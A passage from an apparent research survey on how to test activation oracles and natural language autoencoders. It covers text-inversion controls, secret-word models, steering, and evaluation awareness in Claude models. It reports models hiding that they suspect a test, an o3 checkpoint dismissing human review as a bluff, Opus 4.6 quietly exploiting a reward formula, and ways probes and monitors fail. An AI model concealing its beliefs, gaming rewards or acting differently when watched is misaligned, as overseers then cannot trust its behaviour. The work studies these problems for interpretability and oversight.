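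The targets were also unreliable on these facts. They answered over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%. On the yes/no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the models whose activations they were reading, so those oracles did not get their answers by copying ones that the target could readily give.

### Facts that the target never learned

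In the earlier reverse experiment, only the verbalizer had information about the invented people, and it often gave their "right" attributes anyway. Luck explains more of this for some methods than for others.

The decoder gave one answer to each question. No attribute had more than ten possible values, and a guess among ten equally common values is right 10% of the time. The decoder scored 12% on countries, between 23% and 28% on drinks, music, sports and board games, and 45% on foods. The score on countries is about what guessing would produce. If some values were much more common than others, guessing the common ones could also produce scores in the twenties, but 45% is hard to reach that way.

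For Patchscopes the calculation is different because of its 32 attempts. If every output were an independent guess among ten values, the chance of at least one hit would be

$$1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 0.97$$

Patchscopes' actual scores ranged from 24% to 50%, so most of its outputs must have repeated each other or named no value at all. The score it would get by luck depends on how many different values it named. If it named four of the ten, it would be right 40% of the time by luck, close to its average of 37%. These scores therefore don't show that Patchscopes connected the people with their attributes.

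A companion experiment also suggests that luck played a large part. In it, the target model knew the people in the test, but the verbalizer had learned only about other people from the same invented world. The verbalizer averaged 24%, compared with 27% when the target knew nothing. A linear probe fitted to the target's activations averaged 25%. Except for the result on foods, all of these results could come from guessing from a short list.

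Even a lucky correct answer, such as "Zephyrball", is unfaithful because it has to come from the verbalizer's own weights. Chance matters only for the further question of whether those weights store what a particular person liked.

### Asking with no activation at all

A verbalizer's own knowledge is easiest to detect when the verbalizer has nothing to read. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports this control on the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models. Earlier work found that Qwen3-32B has learned facts about topics the Chinese government censors, but refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. The researchers took activations from prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square and the detention of Uyghurs, and asked the oracle whether the model was hiding something and, if so, what.

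The oracle revealed censored facts, but it also did so with no activation inserted, and on Falun Gong and Tiananmen it sometimes revealed more without one. An ordinary copy of Qwen given the transcript did about as well on most of the prompts. The oracle began as a copy of Qwen3, so it already contained both the facts and the censorship. The researchers suspect that training it to answer all kinds of questions partly undid the censorship.

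Three prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that an oracle's answer can be accurate, specific and new to the user without being evidence about the target model. An empty slot is unlike anything in the oracle's training data, and the oracle might behave oddly for that reason alone. Inserting an activation from an unrelated text is therefore a useful second control.

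### The same words in two different states

The same project included an identical-token test. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of puzzles. One puzzle in each pair included all the information needed to solve it, such as the length and width of a swimming pool, while the other left something out, giving only the pool's floor area. They had Qwen3-32B reason about both versions and looked for neutral phrases that occurred in its reasoning about each, such as "That means we only need to", which gave them 54 pairs of activations from identical words. The oracle had to judge whether information was missing.

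It gave the same verdict on both members of 53 pairs, and it never correctly named what was missing. It also reported missing information in 59% of the cases where the puzzle was complete.

The value of a verdict as evidence depends on how much more often the oracle gives it when it is true than when it is false. The *likelihood ratio* measures this:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{information is missing})}{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{nothing is missing})}$$

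Multiplying the odds before hearing the verdict by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

1. With complete puzzles, the oracle reported missing information in 59% of 54 cases, or 32.
2. Only one pair received different verdicts, so with incomplete puzzles it must have done so in either 31 or 33 cases.
3. The likelihood ratio of the verdict "something is missing" is therefore 31/32 or 33/32, which is 0.97 or 1.03.
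4. Someone who thought the chance of missing information was 50% should now put it at 49% or 51%.

The opposite verdict is equally weak evidence, with a ratio of 0.95 or 1.05. The sample is small, but a larger one would probably not show the oracle's verdicts to be much more informative. Even if the oracle gave different verdicts on one pair in ten, always in the right direction, the ratio would be only about 1.17, which would raise a probability of 50% to 54%. An auditor who tested the oracle only on incomplete puzzles would have missed this, because the oracle would have been right about 60% of the time.

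The calculation shows that the verdict carries almost no evidence, but not whether the activation carries any. Qwen may not have detected that anything was missing. If so, its activations would not have differed in the relevant way, and no verbalizer could have passed. A linear probe that separated the two sets of activations would have ruled this out.

Another test shows how earlier text can leak into the oracle's answers. The oracle had to explain why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning, using activations from a few tokens such as "Wait". About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about half of those remained after the researchers removed cases that a model could solve from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that Qwen would change course at the same words but for a different reason. In one case, Qwen had been using an algebraic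 identity to confirm that 17 × 23 is 391, and the edit made it check the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but "units digit" appeared in the text just before the tokens it was reading. Every correct update in the experiment repeated a nearby keyword in this way.

### What AObench changes

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) responds to these criticisms by changing how oracles are trained and introducing AObench, a set of evaluations meant to be hard to pass by text inversion. One of them, "Not Just Reading Tokens", turns the identical-token control into a standard test. The oracle receives activations from the same tokens in different contexts, and its answers should differ meaningfully. Other evaluations cover missing information, secret words, vagueness and invented details.

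The largest improvement came from new training questions. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The score reached 0.435 when they also read several layers, trained on text the target model had written, and inserted the activations more strongly. They still describe the gain in capability as marginal and say their oracles hallucinate frequently.

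AObench also changes how we should read some of the earlier failures. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes/no questions regardless of content, which pushes accuracy towards chance. Bauer and colleagues instead compare the probabilities that the oracle gives to "Yes" and "No", and measure how often a true case gets a higher score than a false one. The original oracle scored 0.83 on detecting sycophancy by this measure, where chance is 0.5, although its accuracy was exactly 50%. The verdicts in the swimming-pool test could hide a similar signal, but a bias towards "No" can't fully explain them, because the oracle reported missing information more often than not.

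The number of activations also matters. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from a single activation and 2.10 from the last 50. With about 20 activations it matched the score of Qwen3-8B reading the full text, and with 50 it scored higher. But more activations also make the text easier to recover, so only the oracle's lead over the text-only reader is evidence that it used information beyond the text.

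### Secret words

The clearest evidence that verbalizers can read privileged information comes from the guessing game with secret words. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of each of four open models to play the game, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They then applied each original model's NLA, unchanged, to that model's three copies. The prompts asked for the secret and contained none of the three words.

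Up to the start of the reply, the three copies of a model received the same text. At those positions, the explanations named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain this difference, because the text and the verbalizer were the same for all three copies and only the target's weights differed.

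The likelihood ratio here is at least 12/2.8, or about 4.3. If "moon" and "ship" seemed equally likely beforehand, one mention of "moon" would raise its probability from 50% to about 81%. Multiplying the ratio again for each further token whose explanation mentions the moon would be a mistake, because explanations of neighbouring tokens are not independent.

The ratio also depends heavily on the word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often explanations name a secret word that belongs to another model. Most words rarely appeared by mistake, but for one target model "book" appeared in 40% of the results for models with a different secret. Even if "book" appeared every time for the model hiding it, the ratio could not exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5. A success rate for secret words therefore means little without the false positive rate for each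 word.

Sampling several answers helps too. On this task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time from a single activation. When they asked ten times and kept only cases where at least eight answers agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained, and the oracle was right in 94.3% of them. Agreement can't replace the other controls, however, because an oracle that gives the same answer for every input would also produce perfect agreement.

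Karvonen and colleagues tested two other kinds of secret. Some of their target models had learned to treat the user as a man or as a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender, so a guess would be right 50% of the time. Others followed an instruction hidden in their prompt in base64, a standard way of encoding text, without revealing it. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier technique that looks inside the model. But a simple program can decode base64, so a text-only reader with the full prompt could in principle recover all of them. The task is still a useful measure of whether an oracle can report what the target has decoded, but the instructions are not privileged information.

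### Steering that the text does not show yet

Researchers can also change the model's activations directly. In the tests of the released Qwen3 oracles, they added a vector for "pirate" to the target's activations at increasing strengths. At a strength of 0.15, the target's text barely changed. The oracle detected the steering, but a model that read only the text did not. At 0.5, the text was entirely about pirates.

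The text-only reader rules out the text as the source, and the unsteered run rules out a tendency to mention pirates. That leaves the vector the researchers added. Because they deliberately added a single concept to the activations, the result shows that oracles can detect a state before it affects the output, but not that they would detect a fainter one that arose on its own.

### What the prose gives away about its writer

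Tests based on secrets or steering use a model that someone has altered, whereas Bazzani and Mossing's *latent-knowledge evaluation* uses an ordinary Qwen3-8B. In this test, described earlier, the model identified a writer's native language or age group, or a book's period, better from NLA explanations than from the documents. The researchers had removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer, and the explanations covered only four to eight randomly chosen positions in each document.

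This passes the text-only control when the reader is as capable as the target, and it fits Li and colleagues' definition, since prompting Qwen3-8B mostly failed to elicit the same information. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor who has Opus 4.8 should give it the document instead.

The verbalizer may also have inferred these attributes itself. If some of the notes Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the verbalizer's warm start mentioned learner's English or Victorian prose, the verbalizer may have learned a skill that a plain Qwen3-8B lacks and applied it to whatever text it recovered from the activations. To rule this out, researchers would need to train a copy of Qwen3-8B to write the same notes from the text and compare it with the verbalizer.

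Bauer and colleagues tried a control of this kind for activation oracles. They trained a model on the same task but gave it the text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this control only once, early in the project, and are too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. They also point out that the text-trained model is a copy of the target, so it can compute the same activations itself from the text. If the result holds up, oracles would add nothing for someone monitoring a model whose text is available. They could still show where in the model a piece of information is, or be useful for auditing a different model.

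### What separates the successes from the failures

That last exception covers the best results so far. When training has changed the target model, a reader with the original weights can't reproduce its activations from the text. The secret words and the shuffled biographies are both examples. Steering works similarly, because the added vector isn't in the text either. In the currency benchmark, by contrast, the verbalizer, the target and the text-only reader all had the same knowledge, so there was no privileged information to find.

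A fact that the target has learned must also be active at the position the verbalizer reads. A model needs its secret word when it is about to give a hint, and Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations include the word far more often when the activations come from the start of the reply than from anywhere else. Averaging activations over more positions made recovery steadily worse. Processing "My name is" doesn't require recalling a favourite drink, which may be why biographies are so much harder to recover than secret words.

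The form of the answer also affects whether a verbalizer can report it. When the answer is a single concept, such as "moon" or "pirate", the verbalizer only has to pick up that concept. To say what is missing from a puzzle about a swimming pool, it would have to report how several things relate to each other, and the released oracles never did this.

Most of the successes also involve planted traits, which may be unusually easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues then tested behaviour that models show without special training. On that behaviour, oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders did no better than a reader who had only the transcript.

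## Testing claims about what the model believes

A verbalizer can read an activation correctly and still be wrong about what the model believes. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 that was told humans would review its reasoning whenever it exploited a hint about its reward.

 

In its written reasoning, the model often concluded that the statement about human review was a bluff. Its activations must have contained information about the statement, since the model discussed it at length. An explanation reading "humans will review this" would therefore have reflected information in the activations, but it would have been false as a claim about what the model believed.

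Anthropic's announcement of NLAs makes a claim about belief when it reports that two Claude models "believed they were being tested more often than they let on". Besides finding information about tests in the activations, researchers need to show that the model takes that information as true, revises it when the evidence changes, and acts on it in more than one task.

### Information, acceptance and use

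An explanation that mentions testing may reflect only the concept of testing, whereas a belief requires a whole proposition, such as "this conversation is a test". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" can both be active whether a model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

Showing that a model represents a whole proposition isn't enough to show that the model believes it, because a model can hold a proposition in different ways, which philosophers call attitudes. It could treat "this conversation is a test" as a fact, give it some probability, or suppose it for the sake of argument. A model working through possibilities before it answers may do all of these within a few sentences.

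Chalmers also distinguishes beliefs that are active at a given moment from those that a system only stores. In a neural network, the active beliefs would be in the activations and the stored ones in the weights, so a verbalizer, which reads activations, can report only the active ones.

Theories of what an internal state represents usually appeal to information (what the state correlates with), use (what it leads the system to do), or both. Chalmers discusses a network trained to play the board game Othello. Probes decoded from its activations whether a square held a black or a white tile, which was evidence of information. When researchers changed the activations from "black" to "white", the network chose moves that suited a white tile, which was evidence of use.

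Testing claims about a model's beliefs doesn't require deciding whether language models have minds. Chalmers allows for generalized attitudes that even a thermostat could have, since it represents the current temperature and aims at another. An auditor can use "belief" in this thin sense and still be wrong about what a particular model believes.

### Four published criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses when it writes. They propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

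*Accuracy* requires the state to be correct about matters on which the model should have true beliefs, such as well-known facts. Otherwise the supposed beliefs couldn't help explain why the model performs well. But many other properties coincide with truth on any practical set of sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%.

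*Coherence* requires that the readings fit together. A model that believes a sentence should disbelieve its negation, and a paraphrase should get the same reading. Researchers can check this without knowing the right answers. For example, they don't need to know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even to check that the readings don't show the model believing both. But coherence alone is too weak to establish belief, because readings that track whether most Westerners believe a sentence would also be fairly coherent.

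*Uniformity* means that one way of reading beliefs works across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but observers would then have no general way to find out what it believes.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. In their example, a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. Use is hard to test in general because behaviour also depends on goals. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs, but they write different things.

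Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also change sensibly over time, though they think it may be reasonable to expect this within a single conversation. This criterion is worth adding as a fifth for auditors, because a fixed reaction to a certain kind of prompt could otherwise be mistaken for a belief.

### Tests an auditor can run

These criteria describe a general marker of truth, but an auditor usually starts with one sentence from an explanation. The following tests adapt the criteria to the sentence "The model believes that it is in a test."

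| Criterion | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare readings from known tests and known real use that the model should be able to tell apart | Similar readings in both |
| Coherence | Reword the prompt, and ask an oracle about both "this is a test" and "this is real use" | "Yes" to both, or a reading that changes with the wording |
| Uniformity | Repeat the comparison in coding, chemistry and role-play, with different layouts | A difference in only one subject or layout |
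| Updating | Add credible evidence partway through that the situation is real | No change in later readings |
| Use | Strengthen or weaken the state and observe several unrelated tasks | No change in behaviour, or a change the belief would not predict |

StateWitness, an existing verbalizer, uses something like the coherence test in its scoring. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the verbalizer's score for a question about deception is the margin between two opposite answers.

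A single failed test doesn't necessarily refute a claim about what a model believes. Beliefs can be false, so accuracy is only meaningful over many cases. An early version of Opus 4.6, for instance, appeared to believe, wrongly, that its user was Russian. A model can also fail the use test because the belief is irrelevant to its goals. For example, a model that behaves identically in tests and in real use may still have a correct belief about which one it is in.

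### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether Opus 4.6 recognizes tests without saying so. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and ran the NLA on the activation at each token. The grader described earlier, which agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations, then judged whether each explanation indicated that the model was aware of being tested. If it flagged at least one of the 50, the transcript counted as showing awareness. A second grader checked whether the model had put such awareness into words.

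They applied the measure to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. For comparison, they used internal transcripts from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as well as ordinary traffic from users who had agreed to its use in training. They also included traffic flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks, which is a harder comparison because it can resemble an alignment test.

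The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced awareness. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26% for SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for ordinary claude.ai traffic.

The measure flagged 2 of the 50 Claude Code transcripts, or 4%, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat as an approximate noise floor. Two flags in a sample of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation at 6% is hard to distinguish from the Claude Code transcripts. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified is well above their rate.

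On the blackmail evaluation, the only one where spoken awareness exceeded 5%, the NLA measure was lower than the spoken rate, the reverse of the expected result. Sampling partly explains this, because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the short passage that expresses suspicion. But the NLA missed the suspicion even right beside such passages, so sampling more tokens might not solve the problem. Either the suspicion wasn't in a readable form at those positions and that layer, or the NLA left it out.

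Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is relative. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time, and they recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. A simple calculation shows why. If each explanation had the same independent chance $p$ of a flag, the chance of flagging a transcript would be

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

A rate of 26% would then require a $p$ of only about 0.6%. With the same $p$, sampling 10 tokens would give a rate of about 6%, and sampling 200 would give about 70%. Explanations from one transcript aren't independent, but the rate would still depend heavily on how many of them the researchers sampled.

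One could also ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the question might lead the model to combine clues it hadn't combined while writing, and because a deceptive model might lie. They suspect that a verbalizer given only one activation has less opportunity to draw new conclusions. If so, the verbalizer should add less of its own, but its description of the model's state could still be wrong.

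### Raising and lowering the suspected belief

No one can observe the belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make it stronger or weaker. They compared evaluations with deployment traffic, steered the model, and rewrote the prompts.

They steered the model by adding the test-awareness vectors from the Opus 4.6 audit at every layer while it worked through six evaluations. Steering towards awareness raised the NLA measure on all six and steering away lowered it, including on benchmarks where the model never voiced awareness. They also reanalysed nine alignment evaluations from the earlier audit, with increasingly strong steering away from awareness. On six of these, the NLA measure and spoken awareness were both near zero to begin with. On the other three, both fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

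Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One original was a formal chemistry question with four lettered options. In the new version, a chemist has just measured a compound in the lab and wants to know which of four candidates it is. The NLA measure was equal or lower on all eleven rewritten evaluations, although several differences were within noise.

These results are decent evidence that the measure responds to something connected with testing. All the manipulations moved it in the expected direction, even in analyses limited to transcripts with almost no stated awareness of being tested.

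### Layout, artificiality or belief

Šekrst and Geld object that a state tracking artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. This objection is stronger against some of these manipulations than others. It is strong against the rewritten prompts. The chemistry rewrite removed the lettered options along with the exam wording, so it changed both the layout and the apparent purpose of the question. The comparison with deployment traffic has the same weakness, because benchmarks and user requests differ in many ways.

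The steering results are partial evidence that the NLA was not responding only to layout. The steering vectors came from matched prompts that differed in whether they announced a test, so they shouldn't contain much information about lettered options. Subtracting them still lowered the measure on benchmark questions, which a response to layout alone doesn't obviously explain.

The reply works less well against artificiality, because announcing a test may also make a conversation seem artificial. It also doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested. Subtracting the vector could make the explanations mention tests less often even if the model was only considering the possibility. With positive steering, the NLA may partly have been describing the added vector itself, because the researchers also added it at the layer the NLA reads.

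### Separating layout from context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the effects of layout and context on linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers usually train such probes to distinguish benchmark questions from user chats, which differ in both. Devbunova also trained a probe on all four combinations of layout and context. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

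| Probe | Evaluation, benchmark layout | Evaluation, chat layout | User request, chat layout | User request, benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four combinations | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognize layout. When Devbunova had user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, the probe classified almost all of them as evaluation, but rewriting requests in an academic tone had almost no effect.

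The second probe may have found another shortcut, despite its apparent success. The evaluation prompts in chat layout were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset of everyday dialogues, which give a model little reason to suspect a test. All the user requests came from a different dataset, ShareGPT, so the probe may have learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Consistent with this, neither probe classified any prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluation. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are stand-ins.

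A similar problem affects *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Its probes distinguished evaluation from deployment in six models with scores above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. A control with a random probe makes it unlikely that an arbitrary direction would have worked. But the test prompts came from one benchmark and one collection of user chats, so any consistent difference between the two could have produced the result.

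In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models directly to distinguish evaluation from deployment. On prompts that varied layout and context separately, the best model scored only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508 on these prompts, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. Some models were very good at identifying evaluations in benchmark layout but misclassified nearly all user requests in the same layout.

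That result complicates the objection, because a model that judges by layout may really believe that a user request in benchmark layout is a test. A reading of "test" would then be a correct report of a false belief. Varying layout and context can't show whether the model holds this belief unless the model also receives evidence that should override the layout.

An experiment on Opus 4.6 could go as follows:

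1. Write each task in both a benchmark layout and a chat layout.
2. Near the start of each version, add credible evidence either that the conversation is a test or that it is real use.
3. Write a control version that mentions testing without implying that this conversation is a test, such as a request for help with an article about AI evaluations.
4. Run the NLA at later tokens that are the same in every version, as in the identical-token test, and compare the rates.

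If the model believes it is in a test, the reading should follow the evidence in both layouts and stay low in the control. If the state only tracks layout, the added evidence should not change the reading. If it only tracks mentions of tests, the reading should also rise in the control. Real requests that look artificial, such as templated prompts from a company's software, would test the other half of the objection.

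The existing data suggest that the control matters. Both of the Claude Code transcripts that the measure flagged were conversations about designing evaluations.

### Whether the model acts on it

The audit of Opus 4.6 provides some evidence that the model uses its representations of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing these representations modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The model cooperated more with harmful system prompts and with misuse, while results on other evaluations changed little. We would expect this if the model behaves better when it believes it is being tested.

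Anthropic offers another interpretation, that the model recognizes misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. Suppressing the state would then make misuse harder for the model to spot, whether or not it believed it was being tested. thezvi remarks that this shouldn't be too difficult to check. Researchers could apply the same steering to realistic misuse requests that don't make the model suspect a test. If the model still cooperated more, the effect would not depend on the model believing it was being tested.

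Results from a smaller model show why the direction of an effect matters. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers with a vector that separates evaluation from deployment. Steering changed the model's behaviour on three tasks, while random vectors had no such effect. On harmful requests, steering towards "evaluation" made the model less safe and steering towards "deployment" made it safer, each by 7.5 percentage points.

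A belief that someone is checking the answers should probably have the opposite effect. In the same study, telling models that a grader would assess their response lowered average compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points across 35 models. Telling them that the situation was hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 points in one case. The steering direction may therefore represent something closer to "none of this is real" than to "someone is grading me". The model's behaviour depends on the direction, which is basic evidence that the model uses it, but "evaluation awareness" may be the wrong name for it.

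Nayan and colleagues also found that measures of evaluation awareness hardly agree. Only one of 15 correlations between them across models was significant. How well a probe could identify evaluations from a model's activations was unrelated to how well the model identified them when asked. Evidence from one kind of measure therefore can't replace evidence from another.

### Editing "rewarded" to "penalized"

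Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested another belief claim by changing the explanation and observing the model. They adapted a setting from *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*. The user asks for a random odd integer between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contains a short formula that rewards even numbers. Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number without the formula, but when the formula is present it almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward.

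The NLA's explanations do mention it. They describe even numbers as rewarded, refer to a possible alignment test, and present odd and even answers as both still open. The researchers then intervened in four steps:

1. They chose the token that closes the reward formula, where the activation strongly encodes the reward, and sampled five explanations $z_i$ of it.
2. In each explanation, they changed the references to a reward into references to a penalty, which gave an edited version $z_i'$.
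3. They used the reconstructor, AR, to turn both versions into activations and averaged the differences:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left[\text{AR}(z_i')-\text{AR}(z_i)\right]$$

4. They added a multiple of $\Delta$ to the model's activation at that one token and let it answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations. Odd numbers became much more common as answers, and the effect was larger than when steering with a random vector. Every answer was still a number, so the steering had not simply disrupted the model. The edit didn't introduce the answer as a word, unlike the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the couplet. They therefore treat the result as evidence of a belief.

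Small details of the prompt, and even numerical details of how the model is run, affect whether Opus 4.6 answers with an even number. A larger reward in the formula makes even answers more common, as one would expect if the model takes the amount into account. But the researchers report that the setting appears not to replicate on Anthropic's public API, and suggest this may be because it is a toy problem that doesn't elicit robust behaviour.

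This makes the steering result hard for outsiders to check and leaves the uniformity criterion untested, though it doesn't invalidate the result in the original setup. If the model was already close to switching between odd and even, a fairly small push might also have been enough.

### Belief, instruction or disposition

Šekrst and Geld suggest that the state could be an instruction or a disposition rather than a belief, because the steering vector carries the content of the edit. The model may therefore respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized.

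A model that read such a prompt and accepted it would have the belief, so the disagreement is partly about whether the model accepted the prompt. According to the page that introduced the toy environment, one can't assume acceptance in that setting by adding a statement that odd numbers lead to shutdown and expecting the model to act as if it were true.

A simpler possibility is that the steering erased the information about the reward without replacing it with information about a penalty. The model would then have gone back to doing what the user asked, since Opus 4.6 always answers with an odd number when the reward formula is absent. A random vector is a weak control for this because it isn't aimed at the reward information.

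Different tasks under the same steering would separate these readings. The table gives the answer that each one predicts.

| Task | Belief that even numbers are penalized | Instruction to give odd numbers | Disposition to write odd numbers | Reward information erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose any integer | Odd | Odd | Odd | No added preference |
| Choose a number that will score badly | Even | Odd | Odd | No added preference |
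| Say whether 42 would earn a reward | No | Yes | Yes | Unsure |

The second task is the most useful, because only the belief predicts an even number. The results might be mixed, because the original formula stays in the prompt and the steering affects only one token. The model could still get the correct information from other positions.

### Planting opposite beliefs

Another approach is to finetune the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat a chosen claim about rewards as fact, instead of putting the claim in the prompt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They argue that prompts can't reliably control what a model believes about its grader, because models can be suspicious of what they read in a prompt.

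Planting one belief would not be enough. Suppose a model reads that graders reward a certain coding style and then uses that style more often. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like the style, or the documents may simply have brought the style to mind. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies. One learns that the grader prefers style $f$ while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the alternative. The other copy learns the reverse. With $G$ for the grader's preference and $D$ for the other authority's, they measure

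$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Both copies read about both styles, so an effect of familiarity alone should largely cancel out. In a late checkpoint from an o3 training run, planted beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task by any means changed the model's behaviour on two different honesty tests. Changes on two tests are better evidence that the model uses a belief than a change in one kind of answer to one prompt.

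A gap near zero, however, could mean either that the documents did not plant the belief or that the model has the belief but does not try to please the grader. To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask both copies a question whose answer depends on the belief but not on pleasing the grader, such as which of two programs the grader would score higher.

Researchers could use the same pair of models to test an NLA. They would give both copies an identical prompt that doesn't state the grader's preference and compare the explanations. If each copy's explanations matched its planted belief, the difference could not have come from the prompt or a shared verbalizer. The comparison would cover lasting beliefs that training put into the weights. A belief that the current conversation is a test forms while the model reads, so a claim about that belief would still need the updating test.

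## Testing claims about intermediate computations

Hu and Greenblatt asked Google's Gemma 3 27B how many diagonals a convex octagon has and made it answer without writing any working. It correctly answered 20. An NLA's explanation of the activation just before the answer included both the formula $n(n-3)/2$ and the number 20. Gemma may have put 8 into the formula, or it may have recalled 20 as a fact and the formula without using it.

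The weakest computation claim is therefore that a value, method or plan is present in the activation. A stronger claim is that the model computed it on the way to the output, and the strongest is that the output depended on it.

### What each claim needs

| Claim | Octagon example | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The activation contains the formula. | Another instrument finds it there, and the verbalizer could not have inferred it from the problem | Explanations invented from the problem alone mention it just as often |
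| Computed on the way | Gemma put 8 into the formula and got 20. | The intermediate values 5 and 40 appear before 20, and they change for a hexagon | They never appear, or appear only after the answer |
| Used | Gemma would have answered differently without this step. | Changing only this step changes the answer to one predicted in advance | The answer stays the same, or changes in a way the claim doesn't predict |

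The octagon evidence partly supports the claim that Gemma used the formula. When Hu and Greenblatt ran the NLA on neighbouring layers, the formula appeared from layer 38 and the answer from layer 39. That order is consistent with the claim, but the explanation contained neither of the intermediate values, 5 and 40. A 5 did appear at layer 37, but without any calculation, and the explanation there described the number of diagonals as "a known mathematical fact". Gemma could evaluate the formula when they gave it the formula and $n = 8$, but they did not test whether it had used the formula to reach its original answer.

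A model may perform a computation that has no influence on its answer. Hu and Greenblatt imagine a model that attempts the problem from scratch at every token but answers only from its last attempt. Gemma and the other models they studied may do something similar. Hiding most of the processing between the problem and the last token made fairly little difference to the answers, so an explanation from one of those tokens could accurately describe a computation that the model didn't use for its answer.

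### The Dallas test

The experiment on the capital of the state containing Dallas shows how to test for use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, considered two ways in which Claude Haiku 3.5 might get from "Dallas" to "Austin". It could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link between the two cities. The answer is the same either way, so they had to intervene:

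1. They built an attribution graph from a substitute model with 30 million features. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".
2. They labelled the features and sorted them into groups before measuring the effect of any intervention.
3. They suppressed one group at a time in Haiku. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected the features that prepare the model to name a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't one.
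4. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, took the features for California from that run, and put them in place of the Texas features in the original run. Haiku answered "Sacramento".

If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link, replacing Texas would have left "Austin" in place. If the intervention had merely damaged the model, "Austin" might have disappeared, but "Sacramento" would have had no reason to replace it. The claim about Texas predicted "Sacramento" specifically, and almost any other answer would have counted against it.

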